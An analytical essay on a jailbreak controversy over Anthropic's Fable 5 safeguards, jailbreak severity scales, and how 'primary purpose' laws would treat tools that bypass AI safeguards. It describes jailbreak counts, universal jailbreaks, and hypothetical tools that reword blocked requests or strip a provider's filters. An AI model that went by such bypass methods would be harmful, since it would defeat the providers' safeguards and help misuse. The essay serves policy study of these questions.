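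Scale AI's *Fortress* tests models with more than 1,000 hostile prompts, each paired with a similar harmless one. A model gets one score for its tendency to give harmful answers and another for refusing harmless requests, so a company can't improve its overall result just by making the model refuse everything. *Fortress* covers weapons, terrorism and crime rather than everyday debugging, but Anthropic could test its coding classifier in the same way.

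The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wrote on X that his department had worked closely with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". His statement confirms the approval but doesn't establish whether the original technique was dangerous.

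The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, reviewed the safeguards before the controls ended, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic has accurately summarized CAISI's view of the old safeguards, it is hard to see what general weakness justified the suspension.

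Techzine agreed with Anthropic that the jailbreak was minor at most and called the government's response outsized, though it admitted it knew very little about the specifics. It was wary of Anthropic's next move, which it saw as a bid to write rules for the whole industry. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the settlement as a fragile truce.

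Two outside tests give some idea of how strong Fable 5's safeguards were. In one of them, Hall (2026) reported in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 11 jailbreaks already known to 0DIN worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. 0DIN's business depends on reports of such flaws, and the number of jailbreaks doesn't measure how much any of them unlocked.

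FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI security, tested four models after the redeployment and looked only for universal jailbreaks. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cybersecurity or biological weapons. Its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), reports that each model faced 1,500 attacks built by combining more than 60 publicly documented techniques. FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 and 249 of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none of Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This supports Anthropic's claim that the known jailbreaks of Fable 5 were narrow. However, FAR.AI describes its test as a minimum, and a determined attacker could try unpublished methods.

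### Why some bypasses are harmless by design

Anthropic bases its description of the Amazon technique as minor on its safety margin, which consists of requests it blocks even though they are probably innocent. If all cybersecurity requests were ranked from plainly innocent to plainly dangerous, these would come just before the ones Anthropic really wants to stop.

Someone who only just gets past the classifier is still within the safety margin and receives an answer that Anthropic already thought was probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. Narrow harmful jailbreaks and universal jailbreaks get beyond the margin. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger margin than any earlier model, which should make minor jailbreaks more common relative to harmful ones. It classifies all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported up to 30 June as minor.

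After the redeployment, Anthropic published a more detailed list of what falls where. It sorts cybersecurity work into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power grid, help attackers far more than defenders, and Anthropic intends to block them all.
- High-risk dual-use work, which Anthropic blocks for now, includes penetration testing and exploit development.
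- Low-risk dual-use work includes scanning public systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction, and this category overlaps considerably with the margin.
- Benign work includes debugging, patching and studying how existing malware works. Blocks here are likely to be false positives.

Finding vulnerabilities can belong to either dual-use category, depending on what other models can do. Anthropic is content for Fable 5 to find flaws that widely available models could also find, but wants requests blocked if they involve finding flaws those models could not. A classifier usually has to judge a request before anyone knows which flaws the model will find, so some margin is probably unavoidable.

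The margin also makes it harder for outsiders to judge a bypass, because the provider decides where the margin ends and can answer almost any embarrassing report by saying the result falls inside it. That answer is more convincing if the provider has published its categories beforehand. Anthropic published its detailed list after the suspension, so the list is a better check on future claims than on the claims about Amazon's report.

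A large margin also makes tools harder to judge. Suppose someone writes a program that rewords blocked debugging requests until Fable 5 accepts them. It could get past the classifier thousands of times a day without unlocking anything dangerous. Judged by its results, it is plainly a bypass tool, but it mostly bypasses caution that Anthropic itself regards as excessive for the individual user. The developer may not know whether it also works on requests beyond the margin.

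### Scoring a jailbreak

In response to the episode, Anthropic drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so that companies and governments could agree on how serious a jailbreak is. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores.

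- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available. The top score of 4 is for answers at the level of a human expert, or answers that greatly speed up experts' work, with severe consequences if misused. The score drops if many of the answers are wrong and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good ones.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack the technique works for. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
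- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, gets zero.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the total score gives a provisional level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with another.

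Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging component that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. The flaw became public in December 2021. The example assumes that a jailbroken model found it that month, when no other tool or model could. The capability gain would be high, because even experts would have learned something they could not get elsewhere. If the jailbreak technique found only this flaw, its breadth would be zero. Assessors would then add the scores for ease of weaponisation and discoverability to get the provisional level. They could raise that level further, because Anthropic lists a new, hard-to-find and critical flaw in widely used software as one reason to do so.

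Suppose someone jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds the same flaw. The model has done the same thing as in the earlier case, but every scanner now detects Log4Shell. The capability gain is therefore zero, and the jailbreak is CJS-0 even if the prompt is public and works on the first try.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is CJS-4. A prompt that produces an example of SQL injection already found in common tutorials is CJS-0. SQL injection is a standard way of attacking databases through a website's input fields.

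Measuring a technique against available tools keeps trivial findings from causing another suspension. By Anthropic's comparison, the Amazon technique would score CJS-0. But the score depends on what the tester asked for, so a powerful technique could score zero if a researcher, perhaps out of caution, demonstrated it on an old, well-known flaw.

The other weakness is that one company's poor safeguards can lower the scores of jailbreaks found in another company's models. FAR.AI found a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 for about $58. If assessors count anything an attacker can get from Grok as already available, a jailbreak that gets the same answers from Fable 5 adds nothing and scores zero. That is reasonable for measuring how much danger one more jailbreak adds, but it would also make an industry-wide failure look like a series of harmless incidents. Anthropic's baseline includes "comparable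 publicly deployed resources", but it is unclear whether that covers a jailbroken rival model.

### A later version and its critics

The Frontier Model Forum has since released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Tom's Hardware calls the framework strikingly close to Anthropic's proposal. Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, but Tom's Hardware could not confirm that the company contributed to the framework. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

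The Forum also uses four scores, each from zero to three, and groups them into severity and likelihood. Capability gain again matters most. It limits how far the other scores can raise or lower the final rating. In Anthropic's draft, only a score of zero has such an overriding effect. A jailbreak gets a three for capability gain if it makes the model about as capable in an attack as it would be without safeguards. To get a three for scope, it must work for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without a redesign.

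The Forum also stresses that a zero means ordinary platform policies and security ratings are enough to deal with the jailbreak, not that it is harmless or that a company can ignore it. This would partly answer the objection about industry-wide failure, provided companies act on jailbreaks rated zero.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that when a class of security problem will never be fully solved, organisations need a standard way to describe severity so they can decide what to fix first. CVSS is the system security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws.

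A standard is less useful if the company with the flaw also does the scoring. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Gleave, writes from experience that AI companies listen to his organisation's findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for fixes and do not guarantee that they will act. With a published scale, the two sides would at least argue over particular scores, but the scale would not resolve their disagreements. Most of these would probably be about capability gain, because the provider can test its unrestricted model and an outside researcher usually can't.

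Neither scale depends on why somebody made a technique or tool. If a safety team and an extortionist run the same jailbreak against the same model, it gets the same score. Discoverability measures how many people can get hold of a technique, so one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential scores zero, lower than one posted on a forum. A technique that a criminal spent months developing and keeps for himself would also score zero on that axis.

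This makes the scales a poor guide to whether a tool is legitimate. A researcher's tool may produce a CJS-4 jailbreak because she set out to find the worst flaw before criminals did. A fraudster may openly advertise a "no filter" chatbot for crime even though it is useless and would score zero.

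## What makes a purpose primary

A severity scale scores a jailbreak the same whether it belongs to a safety team or an extortionist. Lawmakers who want to treat the two differently need another test, and the usual one is the tool's purpose. American law has used this test since 1968, when Congress banned devices meant for secret eavesdropping. Congress used it again in 1998 for tools that break copy protection, and a European treaty applied it to hacking programs in 2001. Lawmakers did not have language models in mind when they drafted these laws, and whether the copyright ban covers AI safeguards is a separate question. But anyone who writes a rule on bypass tools will probably borrow from these laws, and small differences in wording change which tools are legal.

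"Primary purpose" is shorthand for four tests that can lead to different conclusions about the same tool. A court may look at what the maker designed the tool for, what it is useful for, what the seller markets it for, or what the supplier believes people will do with it.

### The wording of the four tests

Section 1201(a)(2) of the U.S. copyright title, which bans trafficking in circumvention tools, contains a design test. It covers anything "primarily designed or produced for the purpose of circumventing" a technical lock on a copyrighted work (U.S. Copyright Office, *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*). Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, the 2001 treaty on cybercrime, similarly covers devices and programs "designed or adapted primarily for the purpose of committing" offences such as breaking into computers, intercepting data or sabotaging systems.

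The 1968 eavesdropping law, section 2512 of the federal criminal code, makes it a crime to send a device across state lines while knowing, or having reason to know, that its design makes it "primarily useful for the purpose of the surreptitious interception" of communications (official text on govinfo). A husband who spies on his wife by hiding an ordinary voice recorder under a bed has misused it, but the recorder's design does not make it mainly useful for spying. A microphone built into a fake smoke alarm meets the test much more clearly, because the design hides the microphone.

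Section 1201(a)(2) also covers tools with "only limited commercially significant purpose or use other than to circumvent". The word "commercially" is a poor fit for free software, since a free program can have thousands of honest users and no sales.

A supplier can break either American law through marketing alone. Section 1201(a)(2) covers a tool that its supplier markets "for use in circumventing" a lock, whatever its designer intended. The eavesdropping law forbids advertising any device in a way that promotes secret interception, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Scope of 18 U.S.C § 2512 Prohibitions*. A shop may sell an ordinary voice recorder for dictation, but it commits an offence if it advertises the recorder as a way to bug a spouse.

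Under section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act, whether supplying a tool is legal depends only on the supplier's state of mind. It is a crime to supply an article "believing that it is likely to be used" to commit a computer misuse offence or help with one. It is also a crime to make, adapt or supply an article "intending it to be used" that way. The maximum sentence is two years. An "article" includes any program or data in electronic form, and the section doesn't use the word "primarily", so it can apply to a legitimate network scanner as easily as to a virus.

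How these laws combine the tests matters as much as the tests themselves. Congress joined the three parts of section 1201(a)(2) with "or", so a supplier who fails any one of them (design, usefulness or marketing) breaks the law. By contrast, the Budapest Convention requires a prosecutor to prove that the tool was designed primarily for crime, that the defendant intended it for an offence, and that the defendant had no right to act as he did.

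### How drafters handled dual-use tools

The explanatory report to the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention records how the drafters arrived at "primarily". They debated at length whether to cover only devices designed "exclusively or specifically" for crime, which would have excluded every dual-use tool. But they thought this would make the offence almost impossible to prove, since a defendant would only have needed to point to one legitimate use.

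The drafters also rejected the opposite approach of covering every device, including those made and sold legally. Guilt would then have depended entirely on the defendant's intent. As a compromise, they covered devices "objectively designed, or adapted, primarily" for an offence, and they expected this wording to usually exclude dual-use tools.

The drafters worried that even this would criminalise too much, so they also required direct intent that the device be used for an offence. They stated that the article does not cover tools created for authorised testing or for protecting a computer system, such as the "cracking-devices" and network analysers that companies use to check their own products. That description clearly covers a company that attacks its own chatbot with its own software, but not a researcher who attacks someone else's chatbot without asking.

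The UK is a party to the Convention, yet section 3A closely resembles the approach the drafters rejected. It covers any article, so only a person's state of mind separates criminal from lawful conduct. The Convention permits this, because the Council of Europe describes its list of offences as a minimum that countries may extend. A country can also enter a reservation to leave out most of the offence on tools, as long as it still punishes the sale or distribution of passwords and access codes.

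Germany came closer to a pure design test. Section 202c of its criminal code, in force since 2007, covers computer programs whose purpose is to commit the offences of spying on or intercepting data. The section does not include the word "primarily", and security professionals feared that it would cover the tools they used every day. Several of them complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which on 18 May 2009 found the complaints inadmissible because the law, properly read, did not threaten their work. On the court's reading, someone must have developed or modified the program with the intention that people use it for those offences, and that intention must be objectively apparent. It is not enough for a program to be suitable for crime, or even especially suitable. The court therefore interpreted "purpose" to have most of the effect that "primarily" would have had, which a reader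 of the statute alone could hardly have counted on.

Britain's newest law on tools, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), is stricter. It creates an offence of making or adapting a thing "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of," images of child sexual abuse, and another of possessing or supplying a thing "made or adapted" for that use. A "thing" can be a program, information in electronic form or a service. The maximum sentence is five years. Since the Act does not say "primarily", a person who adapts an image model for several uses, including making abuse images, can't defend himself by saying the other uses matter more. The words "for use" still seem to exclude a general image model that can produce such images if nobody built it to do so.

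The Act also puts part of the burden of proof on the defendant. Someone charged with possessing or supplying a generator must prove that he did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect. Someone who made or adapted the generator cannot use this defence. Anyone charged can argue that he acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, which could cover some safety testing, though these sections do not mention testing by AI companies.

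The offence was not yet in force when the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* was last updated in late August 2026. That text still marked the sections on image generators as prospective, although other parts of the Act had taken effect on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), written for police forces.

### Bypassing a lock or committing a crime

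All of these tests must specify a forbidden purpose, and the choice of purpose makes more difference than the word "primarily". The forbidden purpose is circumvention under section 1201 and crime under the Budapest Convention. Many tools, including almost everything a red team uses, are plainly for circumvention and not for crime.

In *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes*, film studios sued people who had posted DeCSS online, a small program that unscrambled films on DVD. The defendants argued that its developers had wanted to watch DVDs on computers running Linux, a free operating system. The court found that DeCSS "Was Designed Primarily to Circumvent CSS", the scrambling system, and the Linux argument did not change the outcome. Both accounts of the program's purpose could be true, since its developers may have wanted to unscramble films so that they could watch them on Linux.

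The same applies to an automated tester, which is designed to get past safeguards but may be intended to help improve them. A ban modelled on section 1201 would cover it unless the legislature added an exception for testing. A ban modelled on Article 6 probably wouldn't cover it even without that exception, because testing a model with permission is not an offence.

Congress added narrow exceptions to section 1201. One allows people to make and distribute tools for the "sole purpose" of authorised security testing, provided that the tool "does not otherwise violate" the ban on tools. Read literally, this exception would cover very few tools, because a tool for testing locks is usually designed to circumvent them. A court would probably read "otherwise" generously, so that a testing tool would lose the exception only for a further violation, such as its supplier also marketing it to pirates.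 Another exception covers encryption research, but it lets the researcher pass the tool only to collaborators and to people who check the results, so it does not cover posting the tool publicly.

The ban covers tools made "primarily" for circumvention, while the testing exception covers only tools made for the "sole" purpose of testing, which leaves an odd gap. If a tool is mostly for circumvention and its makers also have some purpose besides testing, the ban applies and the exception does not. A legislature that bans AI bypass tools by function and exempts those made solely for testing would create the same gap. Most testing software also has uses in training, teaching or product comparison.

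### Whose purpose, and when

The four tests concern different people. Design is about the author, usefulness is about users in general, marketing is about the seller, and belief is about whoever supplies the tool. One person may be author, seller and supplier, as when a developer sells her own program. When they are different people, a law based on only one test can miss some of them. For example, a law based only on design can miss a fraudster who buys a legitimate testing tool and resells it to other fraudsters, because he didn't design it.

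Section 1201 deals with this partly by covering anyone who manufactures, imports, offers or provides the tool, so the posters of DeCSS could be liable for a program they had not written. The section also counts marketing only if it is done by the supplier, or by someone "acting in concert" with the supplier and with the supplier's knowledge. If a stranger on a crime forum recommends a university's testing program as a jailbreaking kit, the university has not marketed it for that purpose.

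The UK's section 3A also applies to people who obtain tools. When Parliament created the section through the *Police and Justice Act 2006*, the explanatory notes described an offence of obtaining an article in order to supply it for crime. The present text also covers a person who obtains one intending to use it for crime himself. An extortionist can therefore be guilty as soon as he downloads an ordinary testing tool, while the tool stays legal for everybody else. Judging the person's purpose in this way is more exact than judging the tool's, where the evidence allows it.

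A tool's design is largely settled when its author finishes it, and later misuse cannot change what she designed it for, but its marketing and her beliefs about how people will use it can change from one day to the next. Suppose a developer posts a prompt-testing program in January, expecting researchers to use it, and learns in March that most of the people discussing it are planning fraud. Even if she leaves the code unchanged, she supplies every later copy knowing about the fraudsters, and under section 3A that could make supplying those copies criminal while the earlier supplies remain lawful.

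Hosts have the same problem on a larger scale, because they rarely know what a file is for when a user uploads it. Under an express rule in the British provision on image generators, an internet service provider that stores a user's file commits no offence if it did not know the file was a generator and promptly removed it on finding out.

A tool's usefulness can change even when the tool stays the same. A program that unlocks an online game may become mainly useful for preservation once the publisher closes the servers. A tool can also end up with mostly criminal users when honest users move to something better. Section 2512 reduces this difficulty by tying usefulness to design. The commercial-use test in section 1201 doesn't, so a court might have to decide whether to consider the market on the day of release or the day of the lawsuit.

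### How much of the purpose, and of which part

The laws neither give a figure for "primarily" nor specify what a court should count. A primary purpose is presumably more than just one among several, but need not be the only one. Suppose a program has twenty functions and only one bypasses a safeguard. That function is 5 per cent of the total, but it might account for half the programmer's work and nine tenths of the downloads. A court would reach opposite conclusions depending on whether it counted functions or downloads.

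The belief test in section 3A requires the supplier to believe that the article is "likely" to be used for an offence, but doesn't specify how often. If one misuse is enough, nearly every popular security tool is illegal to supply, because a developer with 100,000 users can be almost certain that at least one of them will misuse the tool. If "likely" refers to the typical user or to a particular customer, the section is much narrower.

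A bypass function may also be one small part of a large program. Section 1201(a)(2) covers this case by applying to any "technology, product, service, device, component, or part thereof". If a media player has hundreds of innocent functions and a module that only unscrambles films, a court can judge the module separately, so the other functions don't protect it. Congress made one concession, which allows a court to consider why a product needs a component if the product's sole purpose is to keep minors away from material on the internet. This suggests that the need for a component matters less for other products, though a court might not draw that inference.

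The eavesdropping law also refers to components, but for another reason. In an archived copy of the statute, under the title *Manufacture, Distribution, Possession, and Advertising*, the words "or any component thereof" concern whether a device or part of it has travelled through the mail or across a border, which gives the federal government jurisdiction. The whole device must still be primarily useful for spying, so a prosecutor couldn't use those words to condemn a telephone because of one microphone inside it.

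Part of an AI tool may be easy to separate from the rest and useless on its own. A prompt collection can be a single text file within a testing program. A small file of extra weights can alter an image model, but it does nothing until somebody loads it alongside the original model. The British definition of a "thing" seems wide enough to include such a file by itself, since it covers information in electronic form and the offence extends to facilitating the creation of images.

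### What happens after a tool is adapted

A model with its refusals removed starts as someone else's legitimate product. The Budapest Convention's phrase "designed or adapted" covers the later alteration, and the German court's reading includes modification as well as development. The person who adapts the tool gives it a new purpose and is responsible for that purpose, but this does not change the original author's purpose.

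Section 1201 covers anyone who "produced" a tool for the forbidden purpose. It does not say "adapted", but an altered program is arguably a new product. The word "manufactures" in the eavesdropping law can arguably be read the same way. The outcome is probably similar, though a defendant would have more to argue.

Adaptation appears to be the main concern behind the British offence on image generators. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes it as an offence to "adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply" a generator. The factsheet doesn't mention making one from scratch, although the Act covers that too.

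Responsibility is harder to assign when the developer makes a tool easy to adapt. A developer might release a client program with its filters on, document where the filter settings are, and leave users to remove the filters themselves. A design test could still apply if this openness had no other explanation, but programmers usually have good reasons to document settings and make software easy to modify. The only real difference between helpful documentation and a bypass tool that leaves one step to the user is then the developer's state of mind.

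### One client program under the four tests

The tests can give very different results for the same tool, as an invented example shows. A developer writes a desktop client for a chatbot service, for people who dislike the provider's own app. The client has about thirty functions, including a better interface, folders and a searchable history. It also removes the filter settings that the provider's app applies, so users get answers that the provider meant to block. The client's website advertises the interface but doesn't mention the filters. In a survey, seven in ten users say they installed the client because of the missing filters. The developer has also read posts on a fraud forum that recommend it.

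Suppose a legislature wants to ban tools for bypassing AI safeguards and is choosing among the four tests. The table gives the likely result under each test, for the whole program and for the part that removes the filters.

| Test | Whole program | Filter-removing part alone | What could change the result for the whole program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for bypassing | Probably legal, since most of the design serves the interface | Illegal | Evidence that the developer built the interface as a cover |
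| Useful for bypassing | Doubtful | Illegal | Whether a court counts functions or users |
| Marketed for bypassing | Legal | Legal | One sentence on the website |
| Supplied in the belief that users will bypass safeguards | Illegal | Illegal | Little, as long as the function stays |
| Supplied in the belief that users will commit crimes | Possibly illegal | Possibly illegal | Whether the developer had read the forum |

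The usefulness test gives the least stable answer. Twenty-nine of the client's thirty functions have nothing to do with filters, and a better interface is useful to everyone who installs it, whatever their reason. The survey supports the opposite conclusion. The result could also depend on the provider. If the provider adds folders and a searchable history to its own app, the client offers little besides unfiltered answers, so its main use changes even though its code has not. Under the commercial version of the test in section 1201, the developer has a good defence as long as people would pay for the interface.

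Under the marketing test, a developer can make the same program legal or illegal by editing the web page that advertises it. The test makes some sense if the aim is to stop people from recruiting users who would not otherwise have thought of bypassing safety measures. It can still seem arbitrary, and it does nothing about users who already know what the program does.

Only the belief test makes the whole program clearly illegal, and only if the forbidden use is bypassing filters for any reason, since the developer knows that everyone who runs the program will do that. If the forbidden use is crime, her liability depends on how seriously she took the forum, because most users may be innocent people who are tired of false alarms. An equally dangerous program from a developer who never reads forums would be legal, so the test gives developers a reason to avoid finding out how their programs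 are used.

The developer could also split the program in two and publish the client alongside a free plug-in that removes the filters. The client would then pass every test, and the plug-in would fail the design test completely, but users would get the same software. If the law allows parts to be judged separately, the result is the same either way. If only whole products can be judged, the developer has a reason to keep the two together, because the respectable interface protects the filter-removing function.

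### The argument for a purpose test

The case for judging tools by purpose can be set out in five steps.

1. Some criminals cannot make the tools they need, and their demand supports a market in such tools.
2. Stopping a tool at its source prevents more harm than pursuing each user afterwards.
3. Many programs that criminals use are also necessary for defence, so a ban on everything capable of harm would stop honest work.
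4. A court can usually tell whether a particular tool is mainly for crime or for honest work.
5. The law should therefore ban tools that are mainly for crime, leave the rest alone and punish people who misuse them.

The Council of Europe's drafters wrote that the need for "hacker tools" creates a strong incentive to acquire them, which may lead to a black market, and that the law should act before anyone commits the offence. They compared this to a 1929 convention against counterfeiting money. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because equipment for forging banknotes has hardly any honest users outside a mint, while hacking tools have many. Their report contains no figures on how much crime a ban on tools prevents.

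Acting against the source of a tool works best when the source is a business. If the police shut down a paid "no filter" service, all its customers lose access on the same day. This works much less well against a free program or an altered model that thousands of people have already copied. A ban can still discourage others from making similar tools, but it comes too late to stop the spread of the one that prompted it.

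The claim that defenders need the same programs as attackers is hard to dispute, and both the Convention and the German decision accept it. The claim about courts is weaker. A court can often find out what a tool does by running it, but deciding what the tool is mainly for depends on the choices described above about people, dates and parts. The statutes settle only some of those choices.

### Objections and replies

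Purpose is easy to disguise. A seller can describe a jailbreaking kit as educational, add a notice forbidding illegal use and include a few harmless functions. A test based on the author's stated purpose would therefore be worthless.

The statutes partly address this problem. The Budapest drafters chose "objectively designed" so that a court would look at the tool as well as its label. They refused to require an exclusively criminal purpose because adding one token lawful function would have been enough to avoid that requirement. Disguise is also difficult for a seller who wants criminal customers, because the seller has to let them know what the product is for, and a court may be able to use the same information as evidence. This argument is weaker for free tools, because their developers need no customers and can keep quiet about what they intended.

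A deeper objection is that the harm a tool does depends on what it can do rather than why it was made. A testing program written by a conscientious researcher helps an extortionist as much as one written by another extortionist. On this view, the law should restrict dangerous tools regardless of who made them, using a measure of danger like the severity scales for jailbreaks.

The usual reply is that a ban based on capability would cover too much. Web browsers, programming languages and general-purpose AI models can all cause serious harm, so prosecutors would in practice choose whom to charge. This is a reason not to ban every capable tool, but a legislature could still limit who may obtain the few most dangerous ones, much as AI providers give their least restricted models only to vetted customers. The British offence on image generators also suggests that the seriousness of the harm already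 affects how strict a purpose test is. Lawmakers dropped "primarily" and put more of the burden on the defendant where the harm is grave and honest uses are few. That seems right, but it would be a poor model for jailbreaking tools in general, which have many honest uses.

A test that looks only at the tool can also harm people with good intentions. McCullagh (2018), in *To Spy on a Cheating Spouse*, points out that under the eavesdropping law, merely possessing a device can be a crime, whether or not the owner uses it for ill. Under the law's wording, at least, a collector or researcher who owns a bugging device and never switches it on is in the same position as a blackmailer.

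Copyright law has a milder version of this problem. The chapter *Digital Millennium Copyright Act* explains that Congress banned tools for defeating copying controls, but not the act of defeating them, because it wanted to preserve fair use, the right to copy some material without permission. But someone who has the right to make a copy and can't write the necessary software may have no lawful way to get that software. A similar AI law could allow researchers to jailbreak a model but forbid anyone from giving them the tools to do it.

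The Budapest approach avoids most of this by requiring criminal intent as well as a criminal design, so the collector and the researcher go free. Some guilty suppliers also go free, because prosecutors find it harder to prove what a program's author wanted than what the program does. For an offence that carries a prison sentence, that is probably better than convicting innocent people. A host deciding only whether to keep a file online can reasonably accept weaker proof.

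## What distribution shows about intent

Toolmakers rarely announce a criminal purpose, so courts, hosts and providers have to infer it. Much of their evidence comes from distribution: how the tool is advertised, where it is sold and at what price, who buys it, and how the maker responds to complaints. American judges developed this kind of reasoning in cases about drug pipes, video recorders and file-sharing software. Those decisions don't directly govern AI bypass tools, but they show which evidence judges accept and how much they think it proves.

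### Pipes, scales and paper clips

American federal law makes it a crime to sell drug paraphernalia. Section 863 of title 21, the U.S. Code's *Drug paraphernalia*, defines this as anything "primarily intended or designed for use" with illegal drugs, and sets a maximum sentence of three years. Some things on the statute's own list, such as bongs, have almost no other use. Scales and razor blades have many, although drug dealers and users buy them too. To decide whether a particular item counts, a court may consider eight factors:

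- the instructions that come with the item
- descriptive materials that explain or depict its use
- national and local advertising
- the way the seller displays it
- whether the seller is a legitimate supplier of such goods, for example a licensed tobacco dealer
- how much of the business's total sales the items make up
- the existence and scope of legitimate uses in the community
- expert testimony about its use

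Six of the eight listed factors concern the sale rather than the object, and a court may also consider anything else that is logically relevant. The list goes back to a model law that the Drug Enforcement Administration wrote for the states in 1979. Thirty-eight states and the District of Columbia eventually adopted the model in some form, according to the appeals court decision in *United States v. Mishra*, available on OpenJurist.

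The U.S. Supreme Court's *Posters 'N' Things, Ltd. v. United States* (1994) explains how to use these factors. Lana Acty's company ran a shop in Iowa that sold pipes, bongs, scales and substances for diluting drugs, and it advertised "Coke Kits". A jury convicted Acty and the company under an earlier statute with the same definition and factors. She received nine years in prison for this and other crimes, including money laundering and helping others make and distribute cocaine.

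Acty argued that "primarily intended" referred to the seller's own intent. The Court held that the phrase refers instead to an item's likely use by customers in general, so a prosecutor doesn't have to show that the seller wanted anyone to take drugs. The Court reasoned that a seller wants to sell and doesn't care what happens afterwards, so under Acty's reading a shopkeeper could escape conviction by proving that indifference. The prosecutor must still prove that the seller knew customers were likely to use the goods with drugs.

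The way an ordinary object is sold can determine whether it counts as drug paraphernalia. Razor blades in general are not paraphernalia, but the Court said that the blades in a particular store may be, because of how the store displays and sells them. One customer's plans are not enough, so a box of paper clips does not become paraphernalia just because a customer remarks that they would be good for holding the end of a marijuana cigarette. The Court accepted that items with several uses might raise harder questions of fair warning in another case, but Acty's shop dealt largely in goods that were plainly for drugs.

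Justice Scalia, joined by two colleagues, agreed with the result but thought a seller's intent could also turn an ordinary item into paraphernalia. On his reading, a druggist who tells a customer how to take drugs with a razor blade has sold paraphernalia. He pointed out that several of the factors, such as instructions and display, are mainly evidence of the seller's intent.

If a legislature applied the majority's approach to bypass tools, it would protect the maker of a testing program whose users are mostly honest, even if a few are fraudsters. A seller who offered the same program on a crime forum, next to stolen passwords, would have much less protection, whatever the seller privately hoped.

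### Video recorders, file sharing and internet access

In copyright cases, if a product has substantial lawful uses, a court can't presume bad intent solely from its design or distribution, even if the distributor knows that some customers infringe. The Congressional Research Service's *File-Sharing Software and Copyright Infringement* (2005) summarises this rule, which comes from *Sony v. Universal*. Film studios had sued Sony over its video recorder, and in 1984 the Supreme Court sided with Sony because people mainly used the machine to tape programmes and watch them later, which was lawful.

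The studios had such evidence when they sued Grokster and StreamCast, two companies that gave away file-sharing software. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd*, from 2005, draws on three strands of it:

- Both companies courted a known source of demand for infringement, the former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that copyright owners had sued.
- Neither company tried to filter copyrighted material out of what its users downloaded.
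- Both companies earned their money from advertising, so they earned more as more people used the software.

The appeal to Napster's users is stronger evidence of intent than the reliance on advertising or the lack of a filter, because the companies chose whom to address and what to offer them. Plenty of lawful businesses make their money from advertising, and under *Sony* a design choice such as leaving out a filter can't prove intent by itself. According to a commentary on Mondaq, a site that carries lawyers' articles, both companies told users that they could provide popular copyrighted material such as Top 40 songs. One of Grokster's products was called Swaptor. StreamCast's chief technology officer claimed that the goal was "to get in trouble with the law and get sued".

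The case also shows how customer support can become evidence of intent. The Court noted that when users wrote to ask about playing copyrighted films they had downloaded, the companies answered with guidance. Another commentary, Mondaq (2005), explains that ordinary technical support, product updates and mere knowledge that people infringe do not create liability.

The Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Cox v. Sony* made complaints much less useful as evidence. A monitoring company sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 160,000 notices linking its subscribers to suspected infringement, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox warned some customers and suspended others, but music companies said this was inadequate, and a jury awarded them $1 billion. On 25 March 2026, all nine justices voted to reverse, according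 to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026).

Under the new ruling, a copyright owner can hold a company responsible for its customers' infringement only by showing that the company induced the infringement or sold "a service tailored to infringement", in the words that Kirkland & Ellis (2026) quote from the opinion. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the outcome but thought the majority had limited liability unnecessarily. She objected that under the majority's rule, an internet provider would not be liable even if a customer walked in and announced a plan to pirate music. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, accept this but reply that the same is true of the power company and of a shop that sells network cables.

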